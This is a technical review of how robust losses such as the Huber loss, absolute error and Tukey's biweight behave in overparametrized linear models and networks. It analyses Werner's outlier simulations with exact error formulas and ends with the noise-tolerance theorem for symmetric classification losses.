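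The derivation assumes that training does interpolate. Under the Huber loss, sufficiently small steps ensure this, because the total loss is convex and has no corners. Under absolute error, the step size has to shrink during training, because the slope of the loss stays just as steep however small the residual becomes, so with a fixed step size the predictions overshoot the labels and jump back and forth across them.

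A broader theorem also covers the Huber loss. The Huber gradient equals that of squared error with a weight of ψ(u)/u on each example, which is 1 for residuals up to δ and δ/|u| for larger ones. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies squared error with weights that may change at every step, as a way to handle training data in which some groups are too rare. It proves that if the training error of a linear model goes to zero, the final coefficients do not depend on the weights. In an experiment on six images of handwritten digits with a model of 784 coefficients, an unweighted run and two weighting schemes all ended at the same coefficient vector.

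Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks. They assume squared error, small steps, a smooth activation function and example weights that settle at positive values. Networks trained with and without the weights then give nearly the same prediction at every input of length at most 1, and the gap shrinks at least as fast as width^(−1/4). The Huber weights all return to 1 once the residuals are small, so they settle at positive values whenever training drives the residuals to zero.

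This is because such a network changes its parameters so little during training that it behaves like a linear model in them. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) contains a similar theorem for linearised networks and convex losses other than squared error. The parameters of ordinary networks move further from their initial values. According to *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026), ReLU networks differ from linear models in that the solution depends on a subset of the examples, and the data determine that subset. A loss that changes the course of training could conceivably change the subset, and therefore the final network.

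Classification needs a separate argument because cross-entropy has no finite minimum. It keeps falling as the coefficients grow, so only their direction can converge. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (Lai and Muthukumar, 2023) shows that for a broad family of convex losses, this direction is close to that of the minimum-norm interpolator of labels coded as +1 and −1. The result requires inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another and nearly equal in length, which is typical when they have far more dimensions than there are examples. MAE falls outside the family because 1 − p_y is not a convex function of the model's output. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) proves that example weights keep their effect in classification when the loss on well-classified examples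 decays polynomially, rather than exponentially as cross-entropy does.

### Reweighted least squares

Statisticians often minimise a robust loss by iteratively reweighted least squares instead of gradient descent. The method starts from some estimate, computes the residual u of each example, gives the example the weight ψ(u)/u, solves a weighted least-squares problem, and repeats. An outlier has a large residual and so receives a small weight, and in a small model this moves the next estimate away from it.

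With more coefficients than examples, the weighted problem has infinitely many solutions, and the pseudoinverse selects the shortest. If W is the diagonal matrix of the weights and all of them are positive, this solution is

(W^½X)⁺W^½y = XᵀW^½(W^½XXᵀW^½)⁻¹W^½y = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The weights cancel, but only with a W^½ in front of y, which Werner's printed formula omits. If the procedure starts at the minimum-norm interpolator, all residuals are zero, all weights are 1, and the next estimate is the same interpolator. Werner notes this and therefore used gradient descent to minimise the robust losses in the simulations.

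Huber weights are always positive, so a single step of the procedure leads to the minimum-norm interpolator from any starting point. Biweight weights can be zero, and then the step yields the minimum-norm fit to the remaining examples. In the example with the typing error, starting at zero gives the outlier a weight of zero, and the procedure settles at (0.5, 0, 0.5), which predicts 1 for the correct example and 0.5 for the outlier. With the same data and loss, but started at the interpolator, the procedure stays at (−33, 67, 34).

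### A numerical comparison

Park, Pelakh and Wojtowytsch (2023), in *Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra*, compared three losses on neural networks, to which the linear derivation does not directly apply. Their networks had one hidden layer of ReLU units, with 12,000 units in the main experiments. The task was to output 1 at the origin and 0 everywhere at distance 1 or more from it, with no training data in between. The interpolator with the smallest norm can be computed for this task, and it is a bump centred on the origin. The norm of a function here is the smallest sum of squared weights, excluding biases, with which such a network can represent it.

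In 15 dimensions, networks trained with squared error and no penalty reproduced this bump, but about 2.5 times as wide. Absolute error gave a similar shape, about 2.8 times as wide, with a value slightly above 1 at the origin. Changing the optimiser had about as large an effect. Under squared error, the width factor was 2.55 for gradient descent with momentum, 2.65 without momentum and 2.75 for Adam. In three dimensions, the optimiser did not solve the absolute-error problem well, even with a tenfold smaller step size and 50% longer training. Runs with the Huber loss ended exactly like those with squared error, because all residuals were below the cut-off of 1 late in training.

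These results agree with the linear theory but test it only weakly, because the data contained no wrong responses and, with targets of 0 and 1, the Huber loss rarely differed from squared error. The experiment suggests that changing the loss leaves the preferred shape of the function roughly intact, but it provides no evidence about outliers.

### Losses with no pull at large residuals

Tukey's biweight loss is lowest at zero residual, but training with it often fails to reach a global minimum. Gradient descent stops where the sum ψ(u₁)x₁ + … + ψ(uₙ)xₙ is zero. If the inputs are linearly independent, this requires ψ(uᵢ) = 0 for every example. Under absolute error and the Huber loss, only a zero residual satisfies this condition, so training can stop only at an interpolating solution. Under the biweight, a residual of size k or more also satisfies it, so training can end with some examples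 fitted exactly and others missed by k or more.

In the typing-error example, the outlier's residual at a start of zero is 101, far above k = 4.685, so the outlier contributes nothing to the gradient. Gradient descent fits the correct example and ends at (0.5, 0, 0.5), with a total loss of 3.66. The interpolator (−33, 67, 34) still has a lower loss, zero, as Liu and colleagues say, but gradient descent with small steps cannot reach it from that start. In Werner's simulations, the training error under the biweight never reached zero, however many coefficients the model had.

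The protection depends on the starting point, not on which responses are wrong. A model that starts at zero leaves out every response of size k or more, correct or not. For example, biweight regression from zero never takes a step if its only training example has inputs (1, 2) and a correct response of 5. A run that starts at an interpolator fits every outlier from the beginning and stays at that interpolator.

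### Stopping before the end

Absolute error and the Huber loss also lead to the interpolator, but by a different route from squared error, so stopping training early gives a different model. The example with the typing error shows how large the difference is. Training time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size, with very small steps.

Under absolute error, both examples initially influence the model equally. At time 1/3 the model predicts 1 for each of them, which is the desired fit. After that, the loss on the correct example keeps its prediction at 1, while the prediction for the outlier rises by 1.5 per unit of time and reaches 101 only at time 67. Stopping between times 1/3 and 1 gives a prediction of 1 for the correct example and between 1 and 2 for the outlier.

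Training with squared error reaches nearly the same fit, with predictions of 1 and 2, at about time 0.01, but by time 1/3 the predictions are 18 and 46. The first, for the correct example, rises to 20 before it returns to 1. By time 10 the model has fitted both responses to within 0.01. Both runs pass close to a good model and have the same endpoint, but absolute error leaves a far longer period in which to stop near the good model.

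Some of Werner's runs with the Huber loss appear to have stopped before reaching an interpolating solution. With 50 training examples, the training error reached zero only when the model had more than 50 coefficients, and in the worst cases only at 1,250. When the inputs are linearly independent, every stationary point of the Huber loss interpolates the data, so the runs with a remaining error had not converged. Werner allowed at most 100 iterations.

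Classification shows a similar pattern. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) reports that accuracy with existing robust losses rises fast at first, but under several kinds of label noise it later stalls or declines as the network fits the wrong labels. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that example weights influence deep networks early in training, but that this influence fades once the networks separate the training data. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) attributes the benefit of weighting to this early phase.

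### Penalties on the coefficients

A penalty on long coefficient vectors changes the global minimum itself. Add (μ/2)‖β‖² to the total loss, where μ sets the strength of the penalty. At the minimum, the pull of the examples balances the pull of the penalty, so

β = (ψ(u₁)x₁ + … + ψ(uₙ)xₙ)/μ.

The solution again has the form Xᵀa, but now aᵢ = ψ(uᵢ)/μ. Under absolute error, no aᵢ can exceed 1/μ in size. Fitting the typing error requires a₂ = 67, which is impossible once μ is greater than 1/67, or about 0.015. Under squared error, ψ has no upper limit, so the outlier's influence keeps growing with its residual. The table lists the predictions for the correct example and for the outlier, whose recorded response is 101.

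| Loss | No penalty, trained to the end | Penalty with μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 and 101 | 13.3 and 63.3 |
| Huber loss | 1 and 101 | 1.1 and 2.6 |
| Absolute error | 1 and 101 | 1 and 2 |
| Tukey's biweight, started at zero | 1 and 0.5 | 0.7 and 0.3 |

With the penalty, the robust losses limit the outlier's effect on the prediction for the correct example, as they do in small models, while squared error lets the outlier distort that prediction. If the penalty is weak, with μ at most 1/67, minimising the penalised absolute error gives exactly the minimum-norm interpolator, which still fits the outlier.

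Zhai and colleagues prove a related result for very wide networks trained on weighted squared error with a penalty on the distance from the initial parameters. If the training error still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of the ordinary unpenalised network by at most order √ε. On the six digit images, with a penalty of μ = 0.1, the weighting schemes still agreed and the training error still went to zero. With μ = 10, the training error did not go to zero and the schemes produced different models. A penalty thus makes the choice of loss matter only if it is strong enough to prevent the model from fitting its training data.

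### Many more examples than parameters

When examples greatly outnumber parameters, the model cannot reach zero residual everywhere, and a robust loss can withstand an astonishing amount of contamination. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, study linear regression in which only a share α of the responses has an error of size at most 1. The other errors are arbitrary, but whoever chooses them must do so without seeing the inputs. For independent standard Gaussian inputs and n at least a constant times p/α², the Huber estimate satisfies, with high probability,

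‖β̂ − β‖² ≤ C · p/(α²n),

where C is a constant. With 10 coefficients, 100,000 examples and only a tenth of the responses intact, p/(α²n) is 0.01. The estimate converges to the truth even if α goes to zero, provided that n grows faster than p/α².

The bound comes from balancing two gradients. At the true coefficients, the Huber loss caps the size of each outlier's gradient, and the gradient's direction is unrelated to the error, so the gradients of the n examples largely cancel and their sum is of order √(np). Moving away from the true coefficients adds an opposing gradient from the examples with small errors, of order αn per unit of distance. The estimate settles where the two balance, at a distance of order √(np)/(αn), whose square is p/(α²n). The gradients also largely cancel in least squares, but they are not capped, so the squared error grows with the square of the outliers' size. In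 this example, the squared error of least squares would be about 0.9 if the corrupted nine tenths of the examples were all off by 100.

For inputs that are not Gaussian, d'Orsi and colleagues require that no vector of predictions Xb be concentrated on a few examples. For any set of up to a constant times p/α² examples, the part of Xb on those examples may have at most 0.9 of the vector's total length. An overparametrized model violates this condition as badly as possible, because it can produce any vector of predictions on the training set, including one that is nonzero on only one example. It can therefore fit an outlier without changing its other predictions.

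A large number of parameters does not by itself defeat the Huber loss, however. Norman, Weinberger and Levy (2022), in *Robust Linear Regression for General Feature Distribution*, analyse a method that processes each example once, takes a small gradient step on its Huber loss, keeps the coefficient vector within a length D, and returns the average of all the vectors along the way. The inputs must have mean zero and length at most 1, the true coefficient vector must lie within the length D, and the ordinary noise must not exceed σ. As before, the adversary cannot see the individual inputs. If a share r of the responses is corrupted and the Huber cut-off is δ = 6D + σ, the expected excess risk on clean data, counted as half the squared error, is at most

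δD/((1 − r)√n).

This bound does not include the number of coefficients, so it also covers models with more coefficients than examples. With D = 1, no ordinary noise, half of the responses corrupted and a million examples, the bound equals 0.012, while the zero predictor can have an excess risk of up to 0.5. The bound is not very informative if the inputs' variance is spread evenly over very many directions, because the zero predictor is then nearly as good.

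Without the condition on the mean, recovering the true coefficient can be impossible. Norman and colleagues give an example in which the input always equals 1 and the true coefficient is either 1 or −1. If an adversary flips the sign of half the responses, no method can tell which coefficient is the true one.

In their method, each step changes the prediction for the current example by at most D/√n, or 0.001 with these numbers, so an outlier that is off by 100 remains unfitted after the only step that uses it. A coefficient vector that fits every response would still have the lowest Huber loss on the training set, as Liu and colleagues argue, but one pass over the data ends far from it.

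## Simulations: outliers in overparametrized linear regression

Without a penalty, gradient descent from zero takes a linear model to the minimum-norm interpolator under both squared error and the Huber loss, so outliers harm the fully trained model equally under either loss. For Gaussian inputs, an exact formula gives the size of this harm. It can be used to tell which results in Werner's simulations come from the method and which come from the design.

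### The exact cost of an outlier

Let X contain n examples of p independent standard Gaussian inputs, with p > n + 1. The responses are y = Xβ + ε + e, where ε is noise with variance σ² and e lists the outliers, so that eᵢ is the shift in the response of example i, or zero if that example is clean. Neither ε nor e may depend on X. The minimum-norm interpolator β̂ = X⁺y then misses β by

β̂ − β = −(I − P)β + X⁺(ε + e),

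where P = X⁺X is the projection onto the space that the n training inputs span. The first term is the part of the signal that the training inputs do not reveal, and the second is what the model adds to its coefficients to fit the errors. The two are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up.

The space of the training inputs has n dimensions out of p and a random orientation, so on average it contains a share n/p of the squared length of β. The rest is lost. For any vector u, the squared length of X⁺u is uᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹u, and for Gaussian inputs the mean of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ is the identity matrix divided by p − n − 1. This gives

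E‖β̂ − β‖² = (1 − n/p)‖β‖² + (nσ² + ‖e‖²)/(p − n − 1).

Because the inputs are standard Gaussian, this is also the mean squared error on new examples without noise. Noise in the test responses adds σ² to this error.

Outliers enter the formula only through ‖e‖², so twelve outliers of size 100 have the same effect as one of size 346. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Prediction Risk and Estimation Risk of the Ridgeless Least Squares Estimator*, prove a more general result that allows errors to be correlated or have unequal variances. If the errors have mean zero and are independent of the inputs, and rotating the rows of X among themselves leaves its distribution unchanged, then the expected effect of the errors depends only on the sum of their variances. They also tested this on census data by predicting the average wages of groups of Californian men from up to 2,182 inputs after training on 1,415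 groups. Adding noise that was partly shared within fields of study gave almost the same test error as adding independent noise of equal variance, especially when there were more inputs than groups.

The error caused by the outliers falls roughly like 1/p, but so does the recovered signal. On average β̂ equals (n/p)β, so with 50 examples and 5,000 inputs a true coefficient of 1 is estimated as 0.01 on average. In the fitted coefficients, the recovered signal has an expected squared length of n‖β‖²/p, and the part that fits the errors has (nσ² + ‖e‖²)/(p − n − 1). For large p the ratio of the two hardly depends on p, so adding inputs shrinks the signal and the effect of the outliers together without separating them. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021), a survey, calls the loss of signal "signal absorption" and finds it most severe when all inputs have equal variance.

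The zero predictor, which predicts zero for every input, has an error of ‖β‖² here. From the formula, the interpolator beats it only if

σ² + ‖e‖²/n < ‖β‖² · (p − n − 1)/p.

Adding inputs can bring the interpolator's error below that of the zero predictor only if the mean squared error in the training responses is smaller than the variance of the signal. If it is larger, the interpolator's error falls towards that of the zero predictor as inputs are added, but never below it.

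### Werner's design

Werner generated 50 training and 50 test examples at a time and fitted models with 24 different numbers of inputs, from 5 to 5,000. Only 20 inputs had nonzero coefficients, which were either standard Gaussian or uniform between 1 and 2. Models with fewer than 20 inputs used a random subset of those 20. The signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the signal divided by that of the noise, was 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5.

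The contamination affected only the training set. For Y-contamination, Werner added 100 to 10, 25 or 50% of the responses, which means 5, 12 or 25 of the 50. For X-contamination, Werner chose the same shares of the rows and added 100 to a random tenth of the inputs in each, leaving the responses alone. Each scenario ran 500 times, with these methods:

- Least-squares interpolation, computed with the pseudoinverse.
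- Regression with the Huber loss (δ = 1.345) and with Tukey's biweight (k = 4.685), both by gradient descent. A run ended after 100 iterations, or earlier if no coefficient changed by more than 0.0001.
- Sparse least trimmed squares, a version of least trimmed squares that penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, so that it also works with more inputs than examples.
- Robust boosting, which adds up many small models fitted one after another under a robust criterion. For numerical reasons it went only up to 1,250 inputs.
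- Interpolation of a clean subset, Werner's own proposal. Trimmed squares or boosting first picks out the examples that look clean, and the minimum-norm interpolator then fits only those.

The abstract concludes that the least-squares interpolator generalises very well when p is large, "surpassing that of the robust alternatives".

### Outliers in the responses

On clean data with a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 or 5, the test error of least squares was lowest at 20 inputs, peaked at 50, the number of examples, and then fell to a nearly constant level above the minimum. With Y-contamination, the error rose from the start until the peak and then kept falling up to 5,000 inputs, where it was comparable to the error after training on clean data. Werner notes that there is no double descent on such data, only the descent after the peak.

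The formula reproduces all of this. The table gives expected errors for Gaussian coefficients (‖β‖² of about 20) and a signal-to-noise ratio of 5, which makes the noise variance 4. For 20 inputs, where the examples outnumber the inputs, a similar calculation gives an expected error of (σ² + ‖e‖²/n) · p/(n − p − 1). The last column shows the error after removing the 12 outliers and fitting the other 38 examples exactly, or by least squares for 20 inputs.

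| Inputs | 50 clean examples | 12 of the 50 are outliers | 38 clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (the true ones) | 2.8 | 1,658 | 4.7 |
| 60 | 25.6 | 13,359 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 14.1 | 2,463 | 14.9 |
| 1,000 | 19.2 | 146 | 19.4 |
| 5,000 | 19.8 | 44 | 19.9 |

The zero predictor has an error of 20 in every row. With 5,000 inputs and 12 outliers, the interpolator's error is 44, of which 19.8 comes from lost signal and about 24 from the outliers. This is far below the 1,658 of ordinary least squares with the 20 true predictors, but more than twice the error of predicting zero. The interpolator's error is 30 with 5 outliers and 70 with 25.

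The same holds throughout the basic scenarios with Y-contamination and independent inputs. Even 5 outliers of size 100 give a mean squared error in the responses of 1,000, while the variance of the signal is about 20 for Gaussian coefficients and about 47 for uniform ones. By the inequality above, the interpolator cannot beat the zero predictor, however many inputs there are. It also cannot do so with a clean training set if the signal-to-noise ratio is below 1. In those runs Werner found smaller errors beyond the peak than before it, which, according to the formula, is because the estimate shrinks towards zero.

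On the clean data with a ratio of 5, the interpolator with 5,000 inputs beats the zero predictor by 1%. Its error after contaminated training is "comparable" to its error after clean training, but the clean error is a poor baseline because the model learned almost nothing from the clean data and so had little accuracy to lose.

A method that recognises the outliers and leaves them out should do better than the plain interpolator at every model size in the table, and even at 5,000 inputs its error is less than half the interpolator's. This is hard to reconcile with Werner's conclusion that the plain interpolator outperforms every robust counterpart regardless of the contamination. The difference may have been overlooked because the curves peak in the thousands or above, and a gap between 20 and 44 is hard to see at that scale.

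### How the robust methods fared

The error of the Huber fit had a much lower peak around 50 inputs than that of least squares. With 10% outliers in the responses and a signal-to-noise ratio above 1, the Huber fit's error was still lowest at the 20 true predictors. With 25 or 50% outliers, it rose to a peak at 50 or 100 inputs and then fell. At 5,000 inputs, the error was larger than after training on clean data and grew with the share of outliers. Werner found that the least-squares interpolator outperformed the Huber fit for large p.

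The loss cannot explain this last result, because a Huber fit trained from zero until it interpolates is the least-squares interpolator. If training stops earlier and there are many more features than examples, the Huber fit has only partly fitted the outliers, and its error should be lower than that of least squares. A higher error suggests that the runs did not start from zero, since gradient descent never removes the part of the starting vector that is perpendicular to the training inputs.

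With outliers in the responses and 5,000 inputs, the Huber runs stopped after fewer than 10 iterations on average, with a training error of zero. If a run starts at zero and uses a fixed step size small enough to be stable, an outlier's residual falls by at most about 2.7 per iteration, because the loss caps its influence at 1.345. Fitting an outlier with a residual of 100 would then take more than 30 iterations. So the runs must have started elsewhere or varied the step size, but the paper doesn't specify the starting point or the step sizes.

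Near the peak, the cap of 100 iterations matters more. Werner reports that the Huber runs used all 100 when p was close to n, and over a wider range of p when there were more outliers. The second descent of their test error began roughly where the training error reached zero. Gradient descent is slow near p = n because some combinations of the training inputs have very little variance. The lower peak of the Huber fit is therefore at least partly due to early stopping, which also lowers the peak for squared error. The study doesn't include a comparison with least squares stopped after 100 iterations, which would have separated the effect of the loss from that of early stopping.

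With Tukey's biweight, the test error peaked at 20 or 50 inputs, fell briefly and then stayed constant. For low signal-to-noise ratios it barely changed. The cut-off, k = 4.685, explains some of this. This customary value is meant for scaled residuals, as is that of the Huber loss according to *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), but Werner mentions no scaling. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1 and with Gaussian coefficients, clean responses have a standard deviation of about 15, so a biweight fit that starts at zero gives no weight to roughly three quarters of them. Even at a ratio of 5, it gives no weight to about a third.

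Sparse least trimmed squares handled 10% and 25% of outliers in the responses well, with curves that looked the same as under X-contamination. With 50% it failed, and its error was around 5,000 at every model size. Half of the examples are then outliers, all shifted by the same amount, so the method cannot distinguish the clean half. If it chose the wrong half in about half of the runs and predicted about 100 everywhere in those runs, the squared error would be about 10,000 in them and about 5,000 on average. Interpolating the selected half without a constant term started at a similar error, but for large p the error fell to the level of the other scenarios, because here too the estimate shrinks, whichever half it is based on.

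Robust boosting's error rose slightly with the number of inputs, and more steeply with 25% outliers in the responses. The error of the interpolators built on its clean subsets peaked at 20 inputs and then fell, but with 25% or 50% outliers it stayed higher than in the other scenarios.

### Outliers in the inputs

X-contamination hardly changed the curves of the least-squares interpolator, although in a small model a large shift in the inputs gives an example a lot of influence on the fit. The difference is due to the number of inputs. A corrupted row with 100 added to a tenth of its cells has a squared length of about 1,000p, compared with p for a clean row. Its response is still of ordinary size, so adding a tiny multiple of the row to the coefficients is enough to fit it. In the example with 5,000 inputs, this correction for one such row adds on the order of 0.0001 to the squared coefficient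 error.

The design is lenient in this respect because fitting an ordinary response on a huge input requires small coefficients, which the interpolator already has. Corrupting both the inputs and the response in a row would be a different test, which Werner did not run.

This contamination was harder for the gradient-based methods. The long rows force a step size roughly a thousandth of what the clean rows would allow, so 100 iterations are far too few to fit the clean rows. With 25% or 50% of the rows corrupted, the Huber runs always used all their iterations. The test error peaked at 100 inputs with 10% contamination and at 500 inputs with 50%. The biweight's training error even increased with the number of inputs. These results reflect stopping the optimisation early as much as they reflect the losses.

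### Correlated inputs

In a second design, Werner gave all pairs of inputs a covariance of 0.25. This creates one strong direction, in which all inputs rise and fall together, with a variance of 1 + 0.25p, or 1,251 for 5,000 inputs. The curves had the same shapes as before but were higher. At 5,000 inputs, however, the errors were now considerably higher after contaminated training than after clean training.

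This happens because the outliers distort the estimated coefficient of the strong direction. The interpolator estimates this coefficient much as an ordinary regression with one predictor would, from 50 examples of which 12 are wrong. The resulting error is the term σ²k*/n in the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, with one strong direction (k* = 1) and a mean squared error of about 2,400 in place of the noise variance. This term is between 40 and 50 and does not shrink as inputs are added.

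This design also contains the study's most favourable case for interpolation. If the 20 coefficients are uniform between 1 and 2, they all have the same sign, and most of the signal lies in the strong direction. The zero predictor then has an error of about 270. By the same kind of calculation, the interpolator with 5,000 inputs has an error of about 115 with 12 outliers and about 50 without them, so it learns some of the signal despite the outliers.

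### Inputs with a nonzero mean

For a third design, Werner shifted the mean of every input from 0 to 5 and tested least squares, the Huber loss and trimmed squares. The least-squares interpolator lost its advantage. With outliers in the responses, its error after the peak stayed around the values for small p instead of falling to a low level. The Huber fit got worse as p grew when 10 or 25% of the responses were outliers. The trimmed methods behaved much as they had with centred inputs, apart from fluctuations when half the rows of X were contaminated.

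This happens mainly because twelve outliers of +100 among 50 responses raise the mean response by 24. When all inputs have mean 5, the model can raise every prediction by 24 by adding 24/(5p) to each coefficient, which barely increases the norm of the coefficient vector. The minimum-norm interpolator does this, so its predictions on new examples also rise by 24. This shift adds 24² = 576 to the squared test error, however many inputs there are. Including the signal the interpolator fails to recover and the remaining effect of the outliers, the total at 5,000 inputs is about 610, compared with about 20 for an interpolator fitted only to clean examples.

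Shifted inputs also violate Lee and Lee's assumption about rotating the rows, so their rule that only the sum of the variances matters does not apply. Outliers with random signs would largely cancel in the mean and do much less damage.

The paper's summary does not reflect this result. Its conclusion states that the interpolator outperforms any robust counterpart regardless of "whether the predictors are centered", and its discussion describes the shape of the interpolator's error curve as unaffected. The section on non-centred inputs reports the opposite for Y-contamination. The case matters in practice because most regressions include a constant term, which gives the model the same easy way to raise all predictions at once. The good results for centred inputs therefore depend on knowing that the true mean of the data is zero and on using this knowledge in the model.

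### More examples and larger outliers

In a further set of runs, Werner used 200 training examples, up to 4,000 centred inputs and Y-contamination of up to 90%, with only least squares and the Huber loss. At the largest model size, the interpolator's error was higher than with 50 examples, though still falling as inputs were added. The formula gives an error of about 150 for 50 outliers among 200 examples and 4,000 inputs, against 44 for 12 outliers among 50 examples and 5,000 inputs. At a fixed number of inputs, a larger sample with the same share of outliers makes this interpolator worse, since it has to fit more outliers with the same number of inputs.

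The Huber fit's training error fell to zero at around 500 inputs. When up to 25% of the examples were outliers, its test error was slightly smaller than with 50 examples. When 75% or 90% were outliers, the test error was very large for small p and fell clearly only once p exceeded n.

Finally, Werner raised the size of the outliers from 100 to 10,000. The Huber fit now reached zero training error only at much larger p. With 10% or 25% outliers, its test error was lowest at the 20 true predictors and then rose, with no second descent up to 4,000 inputs. With 50% or more, it peaked at 2,000 inputs and then seemed to decline.

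The least-squares curves had the same shape for outliers of 10,000 as for outliers of 100 because the size of the outliers only multiplies the second term of the formula. The matching shape is therefore little evidence for the interpolator, although the discussion cites it as a point in its favour. Outliers a hundred times as large make the second term 10,000 times as large. With 20 such outliers among 200 examples and 4,000 inputs, the expected squared error is about 526,000, so a typical prediction is off by more than 700 when the signal has a standard deviation of about 4.5. A Huber fit with 20 predictors and 200 examples caps the influence of each outlier at 1.345, whether its size is 100 or 10,000.

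The best robust model in this scenario is therefore a small one, which comparisons at equal p leave out. In practice one would rarely know which 20 inputs matter, though there are methods for finding them that favour sparse coefficients. According to *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, interpolators of this type avoid the minimum-norm solution's loss of signal. However, *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) proves that noise adds more to their error, because they fit it with a few large coefficients rather than many small ones.

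### Exact results with a penalty

The simulations lack an obvious comparison, a tuned ridge penalty. A strong enough penalty shrinks any estimate to the zero predictor, so a well-chosen one does at least as well as predicting zero. *Asymptotic Characterisation of Robust Empirical Risk Minimisation Performance* (Vilucchio, Troiani and colleagues, 2023) derives formulas that can be used to calculate how well. They give the errors of squared, absolute and Huber loss, each with a ridge penalty, for Gaussian inputs of equal variance in the limit where n and p grow in a fixed ratio.

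For squared error, the limiting error has an explicit formula. With 12 outliers among 50 examples, as above, and the penalty that is best for clean data, the formula gives an error of about 20.0 for 5,000 inputs, 19.9 for 100 and 19.6 for the 20 true predictors, though the limit is only a rough guide with so few inputs. The penalised fit is therefore better than the interpolator at every size, but it barely improves on predicting zero. With outliers this large, minimising squared error either fits them or learns almost nothing. Removing the outliers and using the 20 true predictors reduces the error to 4.7.

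The equations of Vilucchio and colleagues also confirm the argument about gradient descent. In the equations for the absolute and Huber losses, a width determines which residuals count as small. When p exceeds n and the penalty goes to zero, this width goes to infinity, so every residual counts as small and the equations become those of squared error. In this limit, all three losses have the same errors as the minimum-norm interpolator.

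Their own examples mostly have more observations than inputs, and a different kind of outlier. A share r of the responses is noise unrelated to the inputs, which pulls the coefficients towards zero however large the sample is. With squared error, the clean test error tends to r² times the signal variance. For r = 0.3 and a noise variance of 1 for clean responses and 5 for outliers, that is 9% of the signal variance. Solving their large-sample equations for absolute error gives about 2.4%, so the robust loss removes about three quarters of this limiting error.

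A positive penalty cannot help with this, because it shrinks the coefficients even more. Vilucchio and colleagues show that all three losses recover the direction of the coefficient vector and only its length is wrong. A clean validation set would be enough to correct the length, but one with the same outliers would not, because the shrunken estimate scores better on it.

They also compared the tuned losses on new data containing outliers at the same rate as the training set. Over a range of settings, the best cut-off for the Huber loss was infinite, which makes it squared error. The Huber loss had an advantage only when the outliers were much noisier than the other responses and neither very rare nor dominant. The transition also appeared when they replaced the Gaussian inputs with 600 random features of handwritten digit images, keeping the responses synthetic and tuning for clean error.

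Other exact results show larger differences. In *Asymptotics of Non-Convex Generalized Linear Models in High-Dimensions* (2025), Tukey's biweight estimated the coefficients more accurately than the Huber, Cauchy and squared losses under the chosen model of outliers, with the penalty tuned optimally for each loss. Tukey's biweight did poorly in Werner's runs, but there it had no penalty and apparently no suitable cut-off. *The Conjugate Domain Dichotomy* (2026) finds that when the noise has infinite variance, the errors of least squares and of ridge regression with a fixed penalty diverge, while the error of the Huber estimator levels off at about 0.19.

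### Theory and a robust interpolator

Werner leaves it to future work to extend the theory of the minimum-norm interpolator to contaminated data and knows of no such results, but some exist. Chinot and colleagues bounded the prediction error of minimum-norm interpolators under arbitrary errors in 2020, and the formula of Lee and Lee covers outliers that are independent of the inputs. Lee and Lee also cite a bound by Chinot and Lerasle for the minimum-norm interpolator. For the example with 12 outliers, this bound is of the order of the mean squared error in the responses, 2,400, whereas the exact prediction error with 5,000 inputs is 24 for outliers placed at random. Most of this gap arises because the bound is loose. With 5,000 independent inputs of equal variance, even an adversary who had seen the inputs could raise the prediction error only to about 30. The bound is far less loose for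 inputs with a strong direction, because an adversary can align the errors with it.

In *Overparametrized linear regression with noisy and missing data*, Park and Lee (2025) propose "Robust Minimum Norm Interpolation", an interpolating estimator for responses that contain outliers. They prove risk bounds that extend those of Bartlett and colleagues, and in their simulations their estimators predicted more accurately than conventional ones. This points in the opposite direction from Werner's conclusion. Werner discusses their paper but did not include the estimator in the comparison, so the two sets of simulations do not compare the same methods.

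## Theory: noise-tolerant classification losses and how they train

A robust loss for regression limits the influence of large residuals. In classification, the usual argument for robust losses is based on a theorem about expected loss. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that for some losses, including MAE, random label noise does not change which classifier has the lowest expected loss. This expectation is over the whole distribution of examples, whereas training minimises the loss on a finite sample.

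### The noise-tolerance theorem

Write L(f(x), k) for the loss when the model's output is f(x) and the label is k. A loss is symmetric if its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the prediction:

L(f(x), 1) + … + L(f(x), K) = C.

The clean risk R(f) is the expected loss on a new example with its correct label, and the noisy risk R_η(f) is the expected loss after symmetric noise at rate η has acted on the label. Take an input x with true label y. The noise leaves the label alone with probability 1 − η and turns it into each other label with probability η/(K − 1), so the expected loss at x is

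(1 − η) · L(f(x), y) + η/(K − 1) · (sum of L(f(x), k) over all k ≠ y).

By symmetry, the sum in brackets equals C − L(f(x), y). Substituting this and averaging over all inputs gives

R_η(f) = ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · R(f).

The first term is the same for every classifier. If η is below (K − 1)/K, the factor in front of R(f) is positive, so the two risks rank classifiers in the same order and have the same minimisers. At η = (K − 1)/K, every label is equally likely whatever the true class, so the labels carry no information about it. The two-class version of this result appeared earlier, in *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014).

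MAE in the form 1 − p_y is symmetric because the probabilities add up to 1, so the K losses always add up to K − 1. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum depends on the prediction. With ten classes, the losses add up to about 23.0 if the model gives every class a probability of 0.1, and to about 41.5 if it gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. The sum grows without limit as the model becomes more certain. Squared error is not symmetric either, but with ten classes its sum stays between 9 and 18.

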